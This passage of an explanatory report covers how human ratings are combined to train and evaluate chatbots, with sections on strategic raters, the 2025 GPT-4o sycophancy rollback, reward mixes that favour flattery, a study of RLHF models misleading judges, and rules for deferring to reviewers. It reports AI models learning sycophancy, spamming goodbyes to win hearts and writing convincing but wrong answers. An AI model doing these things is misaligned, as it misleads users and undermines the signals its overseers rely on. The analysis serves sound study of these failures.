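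Some evidence suggests that the notes it does publish are useful. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful, the figure was 22%. This comparison probably overstates the algorithm's advantage, because Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, used the same survey to choose the algorithm. In a larger survey the following April, its figure was 26%. Notes that appeal to both sides could still be wrong, but Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

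Bridging one divide doesn't protect people on the losing side of another. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X still uses a single viewpoint scale to avoid overfitting. The 30% of each side who dislike the second note might all belong to the same religion. If its members are spread evenly across the political scale, the algorithm won't detect their agreement.

### How raters can exaggerate

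Raters who know how developers will combine their scores may have a reason to misreport them. Suppose five people score how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 10, and give it 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5. If the person who thinks it deserves an 8 reports a 10, the mean rises to 5.4, closer to what that person wants, but the median stays at 5. The median would still be 5 if the person who gave a 6 also reported a 10.

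Exaggeration is harder to prevent when replies have several qualities. In an example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one rater cares only about politeness and another only about humour. Reply A scores 0.5 on each quality, while reply B scores 0.75 on politeness and 0 on humour. If both raters report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as they like politeness, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater then gains 0.25 points and the second loses 0.5.

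The researchers also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. In the example with three jokes, the 70 could claim that the joke on another subject is worth 2 to them instead of 5. If the model has to pick one reply, it then picks the gentle joke, which the 70 prefer, because that joke now has the highest minimum score.

People sometimes organize campaigns to sway ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel owner who asked the channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note refuted a claim the owner had posted on X about Jacqueline Kennedy. It reached "helpful" status about three hours after the post and lost it after about a day, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. The reporters found at least twenty other such requests from this channel and another.

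Some accounts may have unusual influence over Community Notes. Laprevotte's *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the model places new raters near the middle of the viewpoint scale until it has enough data, which makes them look like the neutral judges whose ratings most affect a note's score. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Laprevotte proposes also publishing any note with stronger rating evidence than at least five previously published notes. This would cut successful suppression to 5.6% but let five accounts working together promote 17.7% of their targets instead of 4.0%.

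### The cost of making honesty the best policy

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof form of RLHF with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit.

The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Under the first kind of method, the other nine raters all lose if they want the opposite of what the fixed rater wants. Under the second, everyone loses if nobody likes either option. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less, so the result describes a possible loss rather than a typical one.

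One compromise leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a reply, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

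The method can need a lot of data. With k raters who each make n comparisons, the bound on how far it falls short of the best average result has one term proportional to 1/√k and another proportional to k/√n. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second. Keeping the second term constant would take 16 times as many comparisons from each rater, or 64 times as many in total. The guarantees also assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, which is often unrealistic. For example, a more detailed reply is usually longer. The researchers didn't test the method on real raters or language models.

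A median also gives up some protection for minorities. The median scores for the three jokes are 8, 7 and 5, so a median rule picks the sharp joke, as a majority vote does. The 30 can't change that result, whether they exaggerate how offended they are or report it honestly.

### Whether stated preferences are real

Many raters give inconsistent answers without trying to influence the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, one rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another with much the same meaning.

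These are extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies were common. On three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100, and 17% differed by more than 30.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave the same content scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For instance, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like problems with the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample is small, and the classification depends partly on the researchers' own view of which content people can have an opinion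 about.

Inconsistent answers can shift a combined judgment instead of canceling out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so removing inconsistent raters makes the combined judgment stricter. (The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but the results section reports them as the gap between the two halves.)

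Developers can often improve the question instead of removing the rater. Raters should be able to say that they have no preference, and developers don't need to ask them whether a greeting like "Hi there!" reflects their values. If a rater changes their mind about the answer about Kanye West, developers could ask separately whether it is balanced and whether it answers the question.

### What finer rating scales add

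A yes-or-no question doesn't show how strongly people feel. If 70% approve of a joke, the other 30% might find it slightly tasteless or deeply insulting. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested how much finer scales help predict the spread of opinion in a larger group. Thirty-nine crowd workers in Thailand used an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings.

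The researchers used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method took the percentage who gave each answer and adjusted it towards the typical pattern. The other was a neural network that learned how particular people's answers related to the group's. For example, it could learn that one worker is usually harsh, so a mildly negative score from them suggests that others will be positive.

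With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match what simple averaging achieved with 18. On a 5-point scale it needed about 44% fewer people than averaging, and on an 11-point scale about 54% fewer. The benefit came from combining a finer scale with a method that can use the extra detail.

The savings in RLHF would probably be smaller. On measures closer to how developers train reward models, the network needed 29% fewer people with a 5-point scale. It also needs extra ratings for training. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items and 20 ratings each, or 200,000 ratings in total. The network would need 14 ratings per item, plus 20 more for each of 1,000 training items. That comes to 160,000 ratings, a saving of 20%.

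That example assumes the same people rate everything, which is rare in large projects. The researchers also made the yes-or-no and 5-point answers by grouping the 11-point ones, so they didn't test whether people answer differently on a coarser scale. Finer scales also let strategic raters exaggerate an 8 into a 10, which they can't do when the only answers are yes and no.

### Who should get extra weight?

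Giving people equal weight means that no one gets more say for being wiser, more articulate or more upset. It also spares developers from ranking people's claims, a power they could easily abuse. But collecting one label from each available rater doesn't give people equal weight. In the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, on average about 74% of a comment's raters were White, so White raters' views dominated although no one had decided that they should.

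The argument for giving affected people more weight is that they may have more at stake than others who vote. The 70 who like the sharp joke lose little if they don't hear it, while the 30 are its target. Most of the moderators in the jury study gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. Gordon and colleagues suggest adjusting the jury to the subject, for instance by keeping six seats fixed and giving the other six to women when a comment is about #MeToo.

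Giving affected people extra weight can count their stakes twice. Average scores already reflect how much more the 30 care, which is why the gentle joke scores higher than the sharp one. Giving the 30 more seats makes sense if the scores understate the harm to them, or if the developers have only yes-or-no votes. It is harder to justify if people have reported their stakes honestly on a comparable scale. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. Former members of the religion might have a strong interest in being able to joke about it, and current members may disagree with each other.

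Giving extra weight to considered answers has a different justification. A person who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 hasn't expressed a settled view, so counting their ratings dilutes the views of people who have. But people without settled views are still affected by the result. Suppose half of the 70 answer inconsistently and the developers drop them. The average for the joke on another subject becomes 5.5, compared with 5.2 for the gentle joke, so the decision changes even though nobody's values have changed. Giving those 35 people more information and time, then asking them again, would respect them more than dropping them.

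Equal weight per person is therefore a reasonable starting point for a rule that applies to everyone, with a minimum score required from each affected group if a reply could seriously harm its members. Setting that minimum is a value judgment, which developers should state openly. But they may not need one rule for everyone. The user's preference deserves most of the weight if the joke stays in a private conversation, while the 30 have a much stronger claim to a say if the chatbot is writing a post for thousands of people.

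## When user ratings and expert testers disagree

Users may be the best judges of a joke told only to them, but they can also rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with them when they are wrong. Developers who train on user ratings have to decide how much to trust those ratings when a few experts object. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and later said it had made the wrong decision.

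### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In this case it included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Automated evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company launched the update because of the users' positive response.

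The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

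Employees described a more specific warning from testers than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The Decoder reported that the restored version also had sycophancy issues.

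OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give testers' spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### How mixed signals can reward flattery

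Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9 (these scores are invented). Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
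| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once user ratings carry more than a third of the weight. In general, the tipping point is

honest answer's lead on the primary reward / (that lead + flattering answer's lead with users) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

Testing changes one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose developers add three new signals, each with a quarter of the primary reward's weight, and all three score a flattering answer above an honest one, as users do. Each signal alone has 20% of the total weight, so the honest answer scores higher in all three tests. Together they have 43%, and the flattering answer scores higher. This is one way OpenAI's changes could have gone wrong in combination, as it suspected, though some of them weren't reward signals.

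The stated weights can also mislead if one signal varies more than another. If the gap between the two answers' user scores doubled, the tipping point would fall to 20%.

Meta has published results from a real mixture. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would get a heart emoji, which only about 0.1% of messages did. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained three versions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Compared with the first version, hearts rose by 9.7% in the second and 28% in the third, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. (The smaller rise in hearts is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.)

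The third version also learned to say goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye on every turn. Thumbs-up clicks have a similar bias. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots, explains that users often skip the button when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and click it at the end, when flattery is common. The developers did not train directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used them only to help select training examples.

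Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 0.7 on the primary reward would rule out the flattering answer no matter how much weight user ratings had. This works only if the primary reward gives flattering replies low scores.

### Why approval and quality diverge

Before training, ratings can be a fair guide to quality, because many poor answers are obviously poor. Training then reinforces whatever earns higher ratings. Once the model's accuracy becomes hard to improve, making its answers more agreeable or convincing may be the easiest way to raise its ratings further.

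Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65% of answers overall, and 69% of the answers they approve are right. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, and raters now approve 65% of those instead of 40%, overall approval rises to 77.5%. The model is no more accurate, but only 58% of approved answers are now right.

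Users seem to reward agreement up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people generally perceived supportive but balanced replies as the warmest, and excessively flattering ones as less warm.

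Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one chatbot, which differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest on respect and satisfaction, but gave the ordinary and most sycophantic versions similar ratings.

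These ratings therefore showed almost no sign of a very large difference in reliability. But the raters weren't the people who saw the chatbots give in on factual questions, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred wrong answers. Raters may also have marked the accuracy-first version down for its tone. If so, developers could make it more likeable without making it less accurate.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead?

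*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged the models' work from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

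| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on public chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

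The models' accuracy barely changed after training, but they invented more convincing evidence and wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the judges' own quick tests. The judges spent at least as long on the later answers, so they hadn't become lazier.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models didn't see the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing without being able to learn which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either.

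When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

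The original experiment is still good evidence that those models misled hurried judges, but weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect when the model and the reward model have the information they need. The critics accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has made real products misleading.

### Public votes on chatbots

Companies also use strangers' preferences to compare finished models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site, collects these preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model, and ranks the models by score.

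Voters tend to like long, heavily formatted answers, so the site also estimates how much style affects votes. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), rankings corrected for style have been the site's default since May 2025. Suppose a model wins 64% of its votes against a rival, a log-odds of 0.58. If its longer answers account for 0.40 of that, the correction leaves 0.18, which means the model would be expected to win 54% of votes if both models' answers had the same style.

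Correcting ratings for length and formatting may remove real differences in quality, because a table of doses can be clearer than a paragraph. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government-backed site Compar:IA, points out that earlier work on style correction couldn't tell whether style was a bias or a real part of quality. The correction also doesn't account for flattery in a short, plainly formatted answer.

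Asking raters for reasons might make style influence them less. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters had to justify every choice, the longer answer won only 51% of the time. But the answers were short pieces of role-play, which left less room for length to matter.

Other criticisms concern how companies and voters can influence the ranking:

- In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, luck alone will put the best about 15 points above its true level.
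- *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top rankings. It also cites research in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, did so.
- *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that a single score per model doesn't correctly predict votes between similar models.

These problems matter most when models are nearly tied. The votes still have some value, since the site's founders found that they agreed with expert judgment.

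Some rankings rely on experts alone. *LitReview Arena* (2026) has experts compare AI-written literature reviews, and an earlier site, SciArena, covers scientific questions. Because live expert voting is expensive to scale, *LitReview Arena* also saves its experts' preferences as a fixed dataset for testing later systems. An expert ranking is worth the cost for answers about drug doses, but there may be no experts whose preferences about jokes should replace the public's.

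### Better ratings from users and contractors

Companies can't easily slip gold questions into someone's private conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating how carefully users choose by sometimes showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user who pays attention a fraction η of the time and otherwise guesses will choose it with probability

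½ + η(μ − ½)

If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 74%), a half-attentive user picks it 62% of the time and a guesser 50%. Estimates for any one person are rough, with a standard error of 6 or 7 points after 50 comparisons.

In simulations with 400 users, keeping the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. The method fails if the two models being compared are equally good, because even attentive users then split evenly. It also requires an outside estimate of μ, the rate at which attentive users pick the stronger model, because a user's choices alone don't show how attentive they are. For example, a user who always pays attention (η = 1) picks the stronger model 60% of the time when the models differ slightly (μ = 60%), and so does a user who pays attention only 20% of the time (η = 0.2) when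 they differ greatly (μ = 100%).

The simulated users either followed a reward model or guessed, so the experiment left out people who read carefully and like flattery. If the stronger model is also the more flattering one, those people will look especially attentive. The method could also give a low score to someone with unusual needs that the weaker model serves better.

Another approach is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. Internal documents show the contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic.

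There is good reason to expect this to help. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), the AI researcher John Schulman suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A contractor has less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's business plan. But the contractor has to guess what the stranger meant, and may be reading things the stranger never expected anyone to see. Cox gives no figures on whether the work has reduced sycophancy.

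### What users catch that testers miss

Expert testers are few, and they don't use a chatbot the way the public does. Lambert suspects that people at leading labs overlook some problems because they write unusually clever prompts. Users also know what they were trying to do, so they can tell when a reply hasn't helped, even if it looks good to an outsider.

Meta's character chatbots sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured those English replies. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the developers used failures from live conversations to build new training data. On a set of difficult test cases, the error rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

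An A/B test with live users also showed that one version had overfit to its reward model. A reward model built on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time. But in the test, active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less, and the share of people using it hardly changed. The developers then treated reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning sign. Engagement is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people, but here it helped reveal overfitting that the reward model's scores did not show.

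Complaints may be more useful than praise for finding faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone should read the conversation before developers train on the rating, because users can also give a thumbs-down to a justified refusal. Developers can use groups of similar complaints to decide what testers should examine, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

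### Treating an objection as a reason to investigate

A few uneasy testers shouldn't be able to block an update indefinitely, but developers also shouldn't overrule them just because thousands of users gave it a thumbs-up. If users like flattery, both a sound model and a sycophantic one are likely to do well in an A/B test, so a good result can't show whether the testers are right.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers object to 60% of the bad updates and 10% of the sound ones. When they object, the chance of a problem rises from 10% to

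(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

If users approve of bad and sound updates equally often, the chance that the update is bad is still 40% after they approve it. Suppose also that a week's investigation would catch three-quarters of the real problems. The investigation would then prevent a bad launch 30% of the time, so the delay is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as waiting a week.

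Developers should first turn "feels off" into something testable. They can ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, then have people who don't know which version is which compare the old and new replies. If they suspect flattery, they can ask both versions to assess the same work with and without a hint about what the user wants to hear. When Naveed and Fain ran a test like this, adding "I really like" the work made feedback more positive in 94.7% of non-tied comparisons for the ordinary chatbot and 65.2% for the accuracy-first version.

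Developers should also evaluate different kinds of conversation separately. Lambert suggests that the GPT-4o update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If satisfaction rises by 2 points in 95% of conversations and the quality of advice falls by 20 points in the other 5%, which may include people asking whether to stop their medication, the overall average still rises by 0.9 points.

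If these tests find nothing, the developers can launch the update and watch for the suspected problem in use. They should record each objection and its outcome, because the weight an objection deserves depends on the testers' track record. If the testers in the example objected to half of all sound updates instead of a tenth, an objection would raise the chance of a problem only from 10% to 12%.

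## Deciding when a person should overrule the model

A team can spend a week investigating testers' doubts about a new version, but a reviewer who doubts a single answer usually has to accept or change it on the spot. Whether the reviewer should have the last word depends on how reliable both the model and the reviewer are.

Suppose half of a set of doses are correct. A model judges them with 90% accuracy and a reviewer with 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

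model right, reviewer wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

reviewer right, model wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The model and the reviewer disagree on 26% of doses, and the model is right on 0.18 / 0.26 = 69% of those. Letting the reviewer decide these cases would cut accuracy from 90% to 80%. Log-odds weighting also favors the model in every disagreement, because the model's weight is 2.20 and the reviewer's is 1.39, so with fixed weights the reviewer's judgment never changes the best decision.

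The reviewer's disagreements with the model can still show which answers need another look. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time. If a pharmacist looked up the 26% of doses on which they disagree, and the reference was always correct, overall accuracy would rise to 98%.

Reviewers in real jobs usually see the model's answers first and leave most of them unchanged. Their review helps only if they fix more answers than they spoil. The table is for a reviewer who catches 80% of the model's errors, and it shows how many correct answers they can wrongly reverse before the review does more harm than good.

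| Model's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers the reviewer can afford to reverse | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who wrongly reverses 5% of right answers clearly improves the 90% model's results but slightly worsens the 95% model's. Developers who upgrade a model should therefore measure the value of review again, even if the reviewers' skill hasn't changed. The limits are higher when the errors that reviewers fix are worse than the ones they introduce. If each fixed error would have done ten times as much harm as each introduced one, the limit for the 90% model rises from 8.9% to 89%.

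Inattention can improve accuracy. If the reviewer in the first example approves half of the answers unread, they fix 4 errors in every 100 answers and spoil 9 right ones, so accuracy is 85%. With full attention, they would fix 8 and spoil 18, and accuracy would be 80%. The solution is to give the reviewer different cases, because more effort on the same ones lowers accuracy.

### Learning to defer

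Two reviewers with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help. Suppose 80% of questions are about common drugs and 20% about rare ones.

| | Common drugs | Rare drugs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 97% | 62% | 90% |
| Reviewer A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 85% | 60% | 80% |

If reviewer A takes over the questions about rare drugs, accuracy rises to 93.6%. Reviewer B is less accurate than the model on both kinds of question and should take over neither.

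The oldest way to choose which cases a person should decide is to have the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This ignores the person's accuracy, which may be even lower than the model's on those cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed learning to defer, where the system learns when to hand over a case from both the person's record and the model's. If accuracy is all that matters, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right on that case.

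Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They add one more option, "defer", to the answers a classifier can choose from. Each training case comes with the correct answer and the person's answer, and the loss is

−log P(correct answer) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × log P(defer)

The probabilities of all the options, including "defer", add up to 1. Moving some probability to "defer" lowers the loss on cases the person got right, but on other cases it only takes probability away from the correct answer. Suppose that for a rare drug, "yes" has a 62% chance of being correct, "no" has 38%, and reviewer A has an 80% chance of being right. The loss is lowest when the options' probabilities are proportional to those figures, which gives "yes" 34%, "no" 21% and "defer" 44%. "Defer" is highest, so the question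 goes to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

With several experts, the system can have a separate "defer" option for each, as Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) describe in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. Here is an invented example:

| | Ordinary adult doses (80% of questions) | Children's doses (10%) | Doses for weak kidneys (10%) | Overall |
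|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 97% | 75% | 80% | 93.1% |
| Hospital pharmacist | 92% | 80% | 95% | 91.1% |
| Children's pharmacist | 88% | 96% | 82% | 88.2% |
| Best choice for each | 97% | 96% | 95% | 96.7% |

Both pharmacists score lower overall than the model, but the system does best when it uses all three. On questions about children's doses, the children's pharmacist adds 21 points of accuracy, so if a pharmacist's answer costs $10, handing over such a question is worthwhile when a wrong answer would cost more than about $48.

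To decide when to defer to an expert, developers need that expert's answers on cases with known outcomes, and they need new answers when they replace the model or the expert. The system may also select more cases than the expert can review. If it selects 500 questions for a pharmacist who has time for 50 that day, it should send the 50 with the largest expected gain from deferral.

### Combining a person's answer with the model's probability

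Deferring to either the person or the model discards the other's answer. Developers can use both if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 75% of the cases where it reports 75%. Suppose the model gives a 75% probability that a dose is correct, or odds of 3 to 1. If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time says the dose is wrong, the odds fall by a factor of 4 (0.8/0.2). They become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so the decision changes. Had the model given 90%, the odds would have fallen from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 69%, and its answer would stand. The reviewer should overrule the model whenever its confidence is below 80%, the reviewer's own accuracy.

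Suppose a pharmacist flags 95% of wrong doses and 10% of correct ones. Each flag divides the odds that the dose is correct by 9.5, which is just enough to overturn an answer the model is 90% sure of.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) extended this to questions with many possible answers in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. Their method multiplies the model's probability for each answer by the chance that the person would reply as they did if that answer were correct. Suppose the model gives 50% to a daily dose, 45% to a weekly dose and 5% to a monthly dose, and the reviewer says "monthly". Past records show that this reviewer says "monthly" for 5% of daily doses, 30% of weekly doses and 80% of monthly ones. The products are 0.025, 0.135 and 0.04, so "weekly" is the most likely answer, with a probability of 67.5% (0.135 divided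 by the total), although neither the model nor the reviewer chose it. In image-classification tests, such combinations consistently beat the person and the model alone, and as few as ten labelled examples were enough to estimate the settings.

The formula assumes that, for any given correct answer, the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. A reviewer who has already seen the model's answer tends to move towards it, and the formula then counts the same evidence twice. Developers who plan to combine the two answers should collect the person's before showing them the model's.

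### How people have done with AI help

In most experiments, people combine the evidence in their heads, often badly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The AI systems in those experiments are now very old, but the arithmetic above would predict the same pattern for reviewers who can't tell which cases to leave alone.

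In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions didn't on average, because they helped on some cases and hurt on others. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

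Later trials with language models have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomised 92 physicians to work through cases with GPT-4 or with their usual references. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the other group, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 therefore helped the physicians, but there was no sign that they improved on what it could do without them.

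Members of the public did much worse with a model's help than the model did alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Working alone from the same descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in under 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods. The users often left out details the model needed, or didn't pick the right suggestion from its answer.

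The strongest result comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomised about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the number of readings by 44% with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

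### Raters with search engines and AI tools

Help can also change how good people's labels are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of cleaning up preference data for a reward model, measuring each by the model's average score on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points.

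They then gave the same annotators three kinds of support:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a strict procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

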